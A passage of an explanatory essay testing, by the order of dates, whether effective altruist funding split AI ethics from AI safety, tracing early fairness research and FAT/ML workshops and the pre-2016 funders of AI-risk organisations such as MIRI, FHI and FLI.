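# Did effective altruist funding split AI ethics from AI safety? The claim tested against the dates

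## What does it mean to say that funding split AI ethics from AI safety?

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work on the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. People in AI safety try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and many of them worry most about systems that humans could no longer control. The two fields mostly have their own organisations, meetings and funders, and some of their best-known members have publicly attacked the other field.

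One explanation for this divide is funding. Donors in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, have paid for much of AI safety. According to this explanation, their grants built a safety field apart from AI ethics and so set the two against each other. Part of this claim can be checked against dates, since grants that began in 2016 cannot have caused a separation that already existed in 2014. But people use "the split" for at least four different things, which may have happened at different times, so the check requires knowing which of them the grants are supposed to have caused.

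### The two fields and their donors

AI ethics is related to the older fields of computer ethics, robot ethics and engineering ethics. In the book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute its growth between the 2000s and 2020 to worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms. People in the field come from philosophy, sociology, economics, information science and several other disciplines. Fairness research is the part of the field that defines, measures and tries to reduce discrimination by algorithms. A fairness researcher might check whether a program that scores loan applicants rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another.

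AI safety is harder to define. Safety researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend ("alignment"), how models work internally, and how to test them for dangerous abilities. Many mainly want to lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But the word "safety" covers much more than that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias and privacy. They show that safety researchers and organisations often treat such work as marginal or as outside the field, and they argue that this should stop.

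Their paper also argues that the boundary of a discipline affects what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult as experts, and that these effects grow stronger once journals, departments and funding bodies adopt the boundary. This suggests that a donor who funds "AI safety" with only catastrophe in mind could reinforce a division that the subject does not require.

A group of Oxford academics named effective altruism, or EA, in 2011. Its followers ask donors to compare causes by evidence and argument, and first became known for recommending cheap health measures in poor countries, such as bed nets against malaria. Some of them then took up longtermism, which usually puts preventing existential risks ahead of short-term causes. The movement still accounts for only a small part of all work on global health or animal welfare. But it dominates AI safety, according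 to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication whose main funder is the largest of the donors in question.

That donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky. Campos and Schiff put its grants for the field at $330 million by 2023, and Transformer counts more than $205 million since January 2024. "EA money" means grants from Open Philanthropy and other funders that belong to effective altruism or identify with it. The term excludes the $10 million that Elon Musk gave in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Counting his gift would put the start of the large grants a year earlier.

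### Four things that go by the name of "the split"

AI ethics and AI safety may have begun as separate fields. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, to machine ethics and critical theory, and to science and technology studies, the academic study of how science and society shape each other. It traces AI safety to problems in control theory from the middle of the twentieth century, and to a later community that set out to reduce existential risk. If this account is right, "split" is a poor word for what happened, because it implies that the two groups were once united, which is not obvious.

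Others use "split" to mean that the two fields have separate institutions. AI ethics has two main conferences, both dating from 2018: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT) and the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the literatures of the two fields and took 1,770 AI ethics papers from these conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled a matching set of 1,780 papers by adding the work of 35 organisations and some individual authors to an earlier review.

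Safety researchers put much of their work on preprint servers and on LessWrong, a web forum where many of them also discuss it. Some of the reasons they gave Transformer have little to do with donors. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which feels like years to someone who expects superhuman AI soon, and peer review in computer science is often bad. Until quite recently, most academics also thought the subject "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal. Public funding agencies showed little interest in it either, and the article traces the field's main training programmes to "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors". The separate institutions therefore have at least two plausible causes, universities' lack of interest and funding from a few philanthropists, and the lack of interest helps explain why researchers went to the philanthropists at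 all.

A split can also mean that researchers in the two fields rarely write papers together, a pattern Roytburg and Miller have measured across thousands of papers. This is different from working at separate institutes or attending separate conferences, since people can co-author across institutes or ignore one another for years at the same conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for cases where, for example, researchers from both fields attend a standards meeting and state their priorities, but nobody asks how the two sets of problems affect each other.

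A split can also mean public hostility, which outsiders are most likely to notice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that researchers who work on present harms objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and neglected what the industry was already doing to people. Such hostility does not follow from separate origins, separate institutions or a lack of joint papers, since geologists and statisticians have all three and are not said to be feuding.

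### Who blames money, and for what

Many writers connect EA funding with the rise of AI safety. Far fewer connect it with the split between AI safety and AI ethics, though a hurried reader can easily mistake the first claim for the second.

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several co-authors, describes the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Funding has a clear part in their account. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was pouring money into the movement. She thought that "with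 this infusion of capital" an already tight-knit and well-placed community could get a boost. Some grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund released computer science professors from a semester's teaching. Ahmed said those professors thought of the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

This is a claim about growth. Ahmed had already noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, before the money from FTX, and she set out to explain how its ideas spread to people outside it. The paper mentions that commentators often set this community against AI ethics. But Ahmed and her coauthors chose to study only AI safety, so they offer no evidence on what separated the two fields or whether they were ever united.

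Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society went further in the same conversation. He said money creates "a funnel" that pulls scientists and policy people into one ideology and hides other paths from them. He estimated that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much "oxygen" that was taking up. If he is right, donors could have widened a gap by crowding out other views. The figure alone does not show that any of the fellows would otherwise have worked on AI ethics.

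Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of warnings about extinction, has spent years mapping donors and the groups they support. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the movement's leaders cared most about AI risk from the beginning and used global poverty to draw in recruits. In her account, Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize AI safety in 2016 looked like a change of course only to outsiders. Her evidence is mainly posts from the movement's own forums, some from as early as 2011. If the leaders held these views before the large funding arrived, the views may explain the funding, which counts against a simple story about grants.

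In the *Fortune* article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that the total came to more than $1 billion, from a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Weiss-Blatt calls the result a "top down" movement. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

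Weiss-Blatt offers evidence that EA money built a large part of AI safety, but her history does not claim that this money split AI safety from AI ethics. She also pointed out in December 2025 that the protest group Stop AI, unlike much of the movement, ran on volunteers and had no rich donor. Her Techdirt article does not discuss AI ethics as a field. It describes a conflict between people who warn of extinction and people who want to develop AI freely, including the developers of open-source models. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary film, lists the film's voices on AI ethics separately from its "doomer" figures, and criticises one of the ethics voices, the journalist Karen Hao, over the amount of water that data centres use.

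Much of the press coverage is likewise about who got money rather than why the two fields fell out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes wealthy donors spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously, which created a stream of recruits for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the harms of automated decisions, cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy as a sign of where resources go.

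Complaints about how money is shared are closer to the actual dispute. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, made one of the most prominent in an essay for *WIRED*. Bristow and colleagues list "resource imbalance" among the grievances of AI ethics. People in the field fear that spending on existential risk draws funds and attention away from harms that people suffer now. Some in AI safety deny that there is any imbalance. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, even considers the field underfunded, and estimates that philanthropists spend about twenty times as much on climate change as on AI safety and security. That comparison may be fair, but an AI ethics researcher who could not get a grant has little reason to care about it.

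Campos and Schiff explicitly make something like the causal claim. In their account, the disagreement began over which harms mattered more, and was then "cemented" through episodes in which each side failed to support the other and the two competed for attention and funding. Funding therefore plays a part only in the later stage. Their evidence for that part is thin, because the two episodes they offer were disputes about solidarity and attention, not grants. One was the anger at Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 with warnings about AI but had not spoken up when the company forced out Gebru. The other was Gebru and others' criticism of the pause letter.

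Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as struggles over how to allocate scarce resources such as public attention, preparedness and funding. Competition for money is part of the divide under that definition, so naming it as the cause would be circular. They attribute the tensions to differing views about the nature, importance and tractability of the risks.

### Are there two camps at all?

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a "false binary". They describe the stereotypes, with an apology, in order to rebut them. They argue that members of both fields want regulation, do not trust technology companies to police themselves, and worry that design flaws will be hard to reverse once they are built in. Within each field, people disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether open-source models are dangerous. Many people who matter to the future of AI fit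 in neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, investors and most people outside rich countries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of papers lends this some support, since it found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance as well as the expected differences.

If they are right, nobody can give a single date for the split. A historian who takes a few outspoken professors as "AI ethics" and a few outspoken bloggers as "AI safety" will find an early and bitter quarrel, but the ordinary researchers who wrote papers in each field may have barely noticed each other. Anyone who dates the split therefore has to say whose behaviour the date describes.

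The question still stands despite this objection. The same three authors accept that the fields differ in origin, culture and values, with AI safety leaning towards the greatest good of the greatest number and AI ethics towards the people who bear the heaviest burdens. They say that disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control is arguably a root of the other disagreements. Most people in AI safety think this danger will arrive if the technology keeps developing, while the usual view in AI ethics is that it is negligible for the foreseeable future. Groups with such different beliefs would probably study different things whoever funded them, so belief is a serious alternative to funding as an explanation for the split. The three authors also urge people to settle contested claims with evidence where they can, and give competition for resources as an example.

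### Three strengths of the claim

People who blame EA money for the split can mean three different things. The boldest version is that the money began the separation, and that without it there would have been one field, or at least one conversation. A more cautious version is that the fields started apart, but the money deepened the separation by paying for institutes, fellowships and careers that gave safety researchers no reason to deal with AI ethics. A third version is that money made the separation hostile, whatever caused it, because one side watched the other grow rich. Each version can be true or false independently of the others, so money might have caused much of the bad feeling even if it had nothing to do with the origins of the split.

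| Version of the claim | Order of events to expect | Dates that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| EA money began the separation | Large EA grants, then separate communities and institutions | Each field had its own people, questions and meetings before the grants |
| EA money deepened the separation | Some distance, then large EA grants, then more distance | The distance had stopped growing before the grants, or did not grow after them |
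| EA money made the separation hostile | Large EA grants, then the first public attacks | Public attacks started before the grants |

Testing the claim depends on when the funding is taken to begin. The natural starting point is Open Philanthropy's programme of 2016, because the claim concerns a particular movement and grants large enough to shape a field. Organisations that worked on AI risk had private donors long before then, and a defender of the claim could move the starting date back to the first donation. But nearly every nonprofit has private donors, so the claim would no longer be interesting. The earlier gifts are still a complication to check.

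### What an order of dates can settle

The test rests on the rule that a cause comes before its effect. Political scientists use it in process tracing, a method for explaining a single historical case by following the chain of events from the supposed cause to the outcome. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), a standard handbook, calls this kind of check a "hoop test". Failing the test rules out a hypothesis, but passing it does not prove the hypothesis. In Van Evera's example, a person accused of murder is innocent if they were not in the state that day, but their presence in the state would not establish guilt, because many other people were there too.

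One version of the claim requires EA money to have come before the split, so it is false if the split came first. If the money came first, this version could be true, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it, for several reasons.

A common cause can produce both the funding and the conflict. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the public and politicians were paying more attention to AI than ever before. Campos and Schiff describe how Open Philanthropy then rapidly increased its grants for AI policy, while warnings about extinction made headlines around the world. The criticism of the pause letter came in the same period. ChatGPT's success could account for both the increase in grants and the increase in attacks, but someone who knew only about those increases might well blame the grants. A strong belief that AI might end humanity is a slower common cause. It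 can lead a donor to give and, separately, lead a researcher to lose interest in biased hiring software.

Funding can take years to have an effect, so a fair test fixes the expected delay in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could always explain a missing effect by asking for a few more years. Much of the money went into training young researchers, fellowships and new organisations. A student who wins a fellowship in 2017 may publish little before 2020 and hire nobody until years after that, so grants from 2016 could have caused a gap that first appears in 2021. A delay of several years seems reasonable for research careers and co-authorship. Resentment can develop much sooner, since people can be angry about a grant on the day it is announced.

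Funders also choose whom to fund. Open Philanthropy supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005. Both worked on extreme risks long before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. A donor looking for people who think about catastrophe will find groups that are already somewhat separate from AI ethics. Funding and separation will then appear together, even if the separation came first and attracted the money. The grants may still have contributed to the split if they sustained groups that would otherwise have closed or sought partners in university departments.

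Judging how much difference a grant made requires asking what would have happened without it, as effective altruists themselves do. Campos and Schiff give the example of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company speed up AI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant changed little except Open Philanthropy's influence over the company. A similar question about the two fields is whether safety researchers would have sent their papers to FAccT if Open Philanthropy had never existed. Dates alone can't settle that. A grantmaker's written reason for turning down work on fairness would help, as would testimony from researchers who changed fields for a fellowship. Van Evera calls evidence of that strength a "smoking gun", meaning that it strongly supports a claim if found but counts only slightly against the claim if missing.

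Dates can most easily disprove the strongest version of the claim, that EA money started the separation. For that to be true, fairness researchers and AI risk researchers must not yet have separated when the large grants began. The claim that money deepened an existing separation is much harder to disprove, because even a gap that stayed the same might have closed without the funding.

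## How did fairness research begin, and who supported it?

When the large EA grants began in 2016, fairness researchers had already been publishing technical papers for eight years and had held two workshops of their own. They could also draw on older research on bias in computers.

The best-known work in that older literature is "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. They examined 17 computer systems and sorted the bias by its source. Some came from designers' existing prejudices, some came from technical choices, and the rest emerged only when people used a system in a setting its designers had not expected. One of their cases was airline reservation software. Travel agents tended to book from the first screen, so airlines whose flights appeared further down lost business, whatever the programmers had intended. Students still read the article,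 for example in a course from Data, Responsibly, a project on the ethics of data science.

### Fairness research before 2014

Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote mostly about rules that people had programmed by hand. Data mining raised a harder problem, because the software derives its rules from old records, which may reflect decades of discrimination. At the University of Pisa, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed in *Discrimination aware data mining* that deleting the columns for race and sex is not enough to solve it. They modelled the problem on redlining, the practice by which American banks refused to lend in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A rule that rejects everyone from a certain postcode never mentions race, but anyone who knows who lives there can see that it has the same effect as one that does. They worked out formally when such background knowledge makes an apparently harmless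 rule discriminatory, and tried their method on German credit records.

Three years later Pedreschi joined lawyers and computer scientists from several European universities to write a research agenda for the subject. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) calls it a "vision statement". Lawyers were involved well before the first workshop.

Six months before that statement, Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, from Microsoft, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, had proposed a definition of fairness that many later papers started from. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which they presented at a conference in 2012, required a classifier to treat similar people similarly. The classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, such as admission to a university. The gap between any two applicants' probabilities must be no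 larger than a measure of how different they are for the purpose at hand. Two equally qualified applicants therefore get the same chance, and two nearly equal ones get nearly the same chance. The weakness is that somebody has to supply the measure, which the group described as hypothetical. They also linked fairness to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published data reveal about any one person.

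Latanya Sweeney of Harvard found discrimination in Google's advertising system, which millions of people used. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she searched for 2,184 names on two websites and recorded the ads that the system placed beside the results. On the site with more ads, a name associated with Black people was 25 percent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. These ads appeared whether or not the advertiser had an arrest record for that name. The advertiser told her it had given Google the same wording for whole groups of surnames. Sweeney could not say where the bias came from, and asked whether Google's technology was exposing prejudice that already existed in society.

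American law had a doctrine for harm of this kind, "disparate impact", which lets a person challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody meant it to. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst doubted that the doctrine could cope with data mining. An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity if it predicts how well people will do the job, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. They concluded that the law would need "a wholesale reexamination of the meanings of 'discrimination' and 'fairness.'"

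The *California Law Review* published the article in 2016, but a draft was circulating in 2014. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil recommended it that October on her blog, mathbabe, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), and the law professor James Grimmelmann reviewed it in November in *Discrimination by Database* (2014). Barocas and Selbst also explained the article's argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, before the article appeared in print.

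All of this work is about software that was already sorting people or could soon do so, and it drew on civil rights law, privacy research and statistics. These subjects and sources are better evidence of a separate origin than any later statement about the two fields, because nobody in 2008 or 2013 had a reason to position fairness research against AI safety.

### Montreal, December 2014

Hardt, by then at IBM's Almaden research laboratory, and Barocas, at Princeton, organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. It took place in Montreal on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the two main machine learning conferences.

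At the start of 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large sets of records. The resulting White House report, published in May, warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and asked for more technical expertise to prevent this. "Our workshop takes up this call," Hardt and Barocas (2014) wrote in the programme, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Their questions included how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and whether there were practical ways to test existing systems for compliance with a policy. According to the longer version in the conference's workshop book (NIPS, 2014), the speakers would come from data mining, social science, information security, policy and law.

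One of them was Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft who had moved into computational social science, which uses statistics and computing to study society. She had spent 15 years contributing to open-source software and promoting women in computing, and said in her talk, *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, that this had shaped her view of the day's subject. In a passage that The Living Library reprinted, she told a room full of computer scientists that bias, privacy and inclusion might seem new to them, but "they're not new to social scientists". She wanted computer scientists and social scientists to work together.

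O'Neil attended the event but missed the introduction and the first two talks. She described it in a blog post, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She liked Wallach's proposal but doubted that it would reach finance, where she saw no sign of social scientists working with the people who build models.

Among the other speakers, Michael Tschantz described tests that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising with simulated users who differed only in sex. The simulated men saw many more ads about jobs paying over $200,000. The ads were for career coaching, so the advertisers may have chosen to target men, and O'Neil wondered how far anyone could rely on a result that might change within the hour. Sorelle Friedler presented a method that ranks people within their own group and then uses only that rank, which O'Neil recognised as affirmative action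 and approved of. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same procedure to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu discussed their work with civil rights groups in Washington, which had contributed to the White House review.

O'Neil wrote that when she left her job at an advertising company in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was considering them, as far as she knew. In fact, the European agenda and the paper by Dwork and her co-authors both date from that year. Her mistake suggests how little the various groups knew of each other before Hardt and Barocas brought them together. Her politics were typical of one part of the new community. In a post before the workshop, she said she hoped to get back to New York in time for a march over the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a police officer had put in a chokehold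 that July.

### The later workshops and "Machine Bias"

The workshop met four more times.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Held alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 December 2014 | Montreal | NIPS |
| Second | 11 July 2015 | Lille | ICML, the other main machine learning conference |
| Third | November 2016 | New York | Two events on data transparency |
| Fourth | August 2017 | Halifax, Nova Scotia | KDD, a data mining conference |
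| Fifth | 14–15 July 2018 | Stockholm | ICML |

The European and American groups came together in Lille, where the speakers included Salvatore Ruggieri, one of the three Pisa researchers, and Toshihiro Kamishima, who worked on similar problems in Japan. In New York, FAT/ML and the neighbouring transparency workshop had slightly different purposes. According to Princeton CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* (2016), FAT/ML was meant to help developers build fairer systems, while the transparency workshop was for people who examine existing systems from outside.

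By the last two workshops, some researchers were questioning whether fairness was a technical matter at all. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (Skirpan and Gorelick, 2017) called for the field to adopt an openly normative definition of fairness and to involve more people in deciding what is fair. In its call for papers for the Stockholm workshop, FAT/ML (2018) asked whether it was dangerous to turn questions of fairness into computational problems. A broader conference, FAT*, had begun that February and took over from the workshops.

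The subject reached a wider public between the second and third meetings. On 23 May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation by Julia Angwin and three colleagues of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in several American states saw its scores. The journalists obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated nearly 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with under 24 percent of white defendants.

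The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Both sides could be right. The legal scholar Sandy Mayson gave figures for such a case in a talk that November, *Bias In, Bias Out* (2016). Her figures fit a program that works as follows:

- In one group, 20 people in every 100 will reoffend. The program flags 40, including all 20 of these.
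- In another group, 10 people in every 100 will reoffend. The program flags 20, including all 10 of these.

Half of the flagged people in each group reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable for both. But the program wrongly flags 20 of the 80 people in the first group who don't reoffend (25 percent), and 10 of the 90 in the second (11 percent). Researchers soon proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make a flag equally reliable for both and also wrongly flag and wrongly clear people at the same rates in each.

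The dispute therefore gave newspapers a scandal they could explain and researchers a mathematical problem they could work on. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) ranks the article as perhaps the most significant discovery of its kind. A second White House report on algorithms and discrimination, published earlier the same month, also contributed to the growth that followed. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) says that in the previous two years the topic had grown from a niche, with "a trickle of papers" each year since about 2008, into a major subfield.

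Fairness research therefore took off in roughly the same year that Open Philanthropy started its programme on AI risk, and both fields grew from 2016. Fairness researchers themselves pointed to court software, advertising and civil rights as the causes of their field's growth, though the timing could make one field look like a response to the other.

### Who paid

Salaries probably made up most of the funding for early fairness research. Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), a Slovenian blog's copy of the call for papers, lists seven organisers for Lille, who give a fair picture of where researchers worked. Five were at universities (two at Princeton, the others at Haverford, Arizona and Utah), Hardt was at IBM and Wallach was at Microsoft. Wallach also held a post at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Microsoft's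 *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), which promoted her Montreal talk. "Fairness Through Awareness" has five authors, two of them with Microsoft addresses. Hardt later moved to Google, where he co-wrote another of the field's standard definitions in 2016.

Universities mattered at least as much. At a session on big data and algorithms in January 2016, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, thanked universities for producing much of the research on the programme and for their "substantial long term commitments" to law and public policy.

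The workshops needed little money, and the community does not seem to have had a rich patron. The first workshop was one of many that NIPS hosted on the same day, and the Lille organisers asked only for four-page papers, which authors could still publish elsewhere. The transparency workshop next to the 2016 meeting moved from Columbia to New York University after its organisers learned how hard it is to find a good venue in the city "on a limited budget", as they wrote in Princeton CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*. Barocas helped them look for one.

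Some grants and gifts also supported the research, in addition to the salaries. The National Science Foundation, the main American public funder of computer science, paid for a Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society from 2014. The council was based at Data & Society in New York, which danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, had founded with a gift from her employer. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were among the institute's other early supporters. Google gave money to individual academics, including Anupam Chander, a law professor who thanks the company in *The Racist Algorithm* for an award that supported related research. By the 2017–18 academic year, Google was also paying for a working group on fairness at Berkeley, as Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz (2018) acknowledge in *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop*.

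The programmes and calls for papers do not name Open Philanthropy or any other EA funder, and neither do the acknowledgements from Chander and the Berkeley group. For 2014 and 2015 this is unsurprising, because Open Philanthropy had no AI programme yet. For 2016 to 2018 the absence is weaker evidence, because calls for papers rarely list sponsors and a small grant to one researcher could easily go unnoticed. Still, an EA donor who had paid for much of the field would have left some trace, as Google and Microsoft did.

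The donors with the most obvious chance to influence early fairness research were therefore technology companies, some of whose products the researchers were testing. That is a reasonable concern, but it has nothing to do with effective altruism. EA donors could not have pulled fairness researchers away from AI safety by withdrawing grants at this stage, because there is no sign that they had given any.

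### Did anyone mention superintelligence?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. It warns that machines far more capable than people could end human history. The book was already well known when the Montreal workshop met that December, so anyone there who wanted to argue against it could have done so.

The Lille call for papers included the question of what ethical obligations researchers have when their models affect people's lives. This could have covered catastrophe as well as discrimination, but nobody seems to have raised catastrophe. The schedule from ICML (2015) lists talks on accountability in journalism, discrimination, privacy, predictive policing and the accuracy lost by making models fairer. The programme mentions neither superintelligence nor existential risk, and O'Neil does not report any discussion of them, although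 she missed the opening and admitted that she could not remember everything from the closing panel. The call for Stockholm three years later, when the large EA grants had begun, does not mention them either.

A workshop's silence about superintelligence is weak evidence that its field had split from AI safety, since a NIPS workshop on the genomics of the brain did not mention the subject either. It would be more telling if the subject had been absent from these conferences altogether, because fairness researchers would then have had no occasion to think of it, but it did come up a little. In Lille, Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a talk called "Recursive Self-Improvement" at a workshop on automating machine learning. At another workshop, Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, presented work with Marcus Hutter on general-purpose learning agents. On the day of the Montreal workshop,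 a different group at NIPS discussed how to get good decisions from faulty models and listed "safety" among the relevant approaches, using the word in the engineering sense of avoiding bad outcomes when a model of the world is wrong. One of the organisers, Laurent Orseau, later wrote a paper with a researcher from Bostrom's institute about AI systems that do not resist interruption.

People who later became prominent in AI safety attended the same conferences as fairness researchers, but went to different workshops. This looks more like two specialisms than two opposing camps. The programmes don't attack worries about advanced AI or try to include them.

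At least one meeting was meant to cover both present and future harms. In December 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which had begun making grants for AI safety that year, helped to sponsor a symposium at NIPS on the effects of machine learning on society. *NIPS Symposium 2015* (Conn, 2015) lists Bostrom, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson among the speakers and organisers. The organisers wanted to discuss "present and future consequences", in particular for privacy, military robots, employment and legal liability. A donor concerned with existential risk therefore helped to pay for a discussion of present harms before Open Philanthropy's programme existed. But discrimination was not one of the four topics, and none of the listed speakers and organisers had organised FAT/ML.

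## Who paid for research on AI risk before 2016?

Research on AI risk also had its own organisations before the large EA grants began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts were later used to start LessWrong, founded the oldest of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, eleven years before effective altruism had a name. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* its first official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders set out to build a superhuman machine themselves, and only later turned to reducing the risk from machines that other people might build.

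The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) followed at Oxford in 2005, under Nick Bostrom. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened in Boston in 2014. All three studied threats to humanity in general but took a strong interest in AI.

### The early donors

Timelines Wiki lists the technology investors Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, of Skype, as key donors in the early years. Tallinn gave heavily to MIRI and helped found the Cambridge centre and FLI. James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, endowed what is now the Oxford Martin School, which included FHI.

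Gifts made in 2000 or 2005 cannot be EA money, because the movement did not yet exist. Later gifts are harder to classify. Ties between AI risk groups and effective altruists grew stronger around 2013, so some of MIRI's donors after that were probably effective altruists. Tallinn's gifts are the hardest to classify, because he shares many of the movement's priorities and critics such as Weiss-Blatt count him among its donors. But even if all of his gifts count as EA money, two of the four organisations were already at work before any EA money existed.

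The organisations studying AI risk were small. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 survey of the area, reports that MIRI received $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. The 2013 total was slightly higher, but only because it included a single gift of about $525,000. FHI had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013, or roughly $1 million. The survey has no figures for the Cambridge centre or FLI, which were still new.

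Open Philanthropy followed this field for years before making its first grant, which went to a group that already existed. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff first discussed AI with the Singularity Institute in February 2011, more than four years before that grant. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published objections to the institute's work. One was that programmers might well build powerful tools that only analyse and advise before building machines that act on their own, which would change the problem considerably. He met staff of the institute, by then renamed MIRI, again in 2013 and 2014. In 2014 Open Philanthropy also published notes from conversations with computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

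The survey lists five organisations working on the risks: the four above and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. It names no fairness researchers, although they had held two workshops by then. A survey of risks from advanced AI had no particular reason to include them, but this one also covers topics besides machines that escape human control. It discusses government surveillance and military uses of AI, and lists unemployment among the social issues it does not examine closely. It also suggests that research on long-term risks might help with some present problems, and its examples are surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment, but not discrimination.

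### FLI's grants of 2015

The first large sum for research on AI risk came from Elon Musk, through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 people spent three days discussing the future of AI. Tallinn was the conference's only funder, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Attendees commented on a list of research priorities, which FLI published that month with an open letter calling for more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial".

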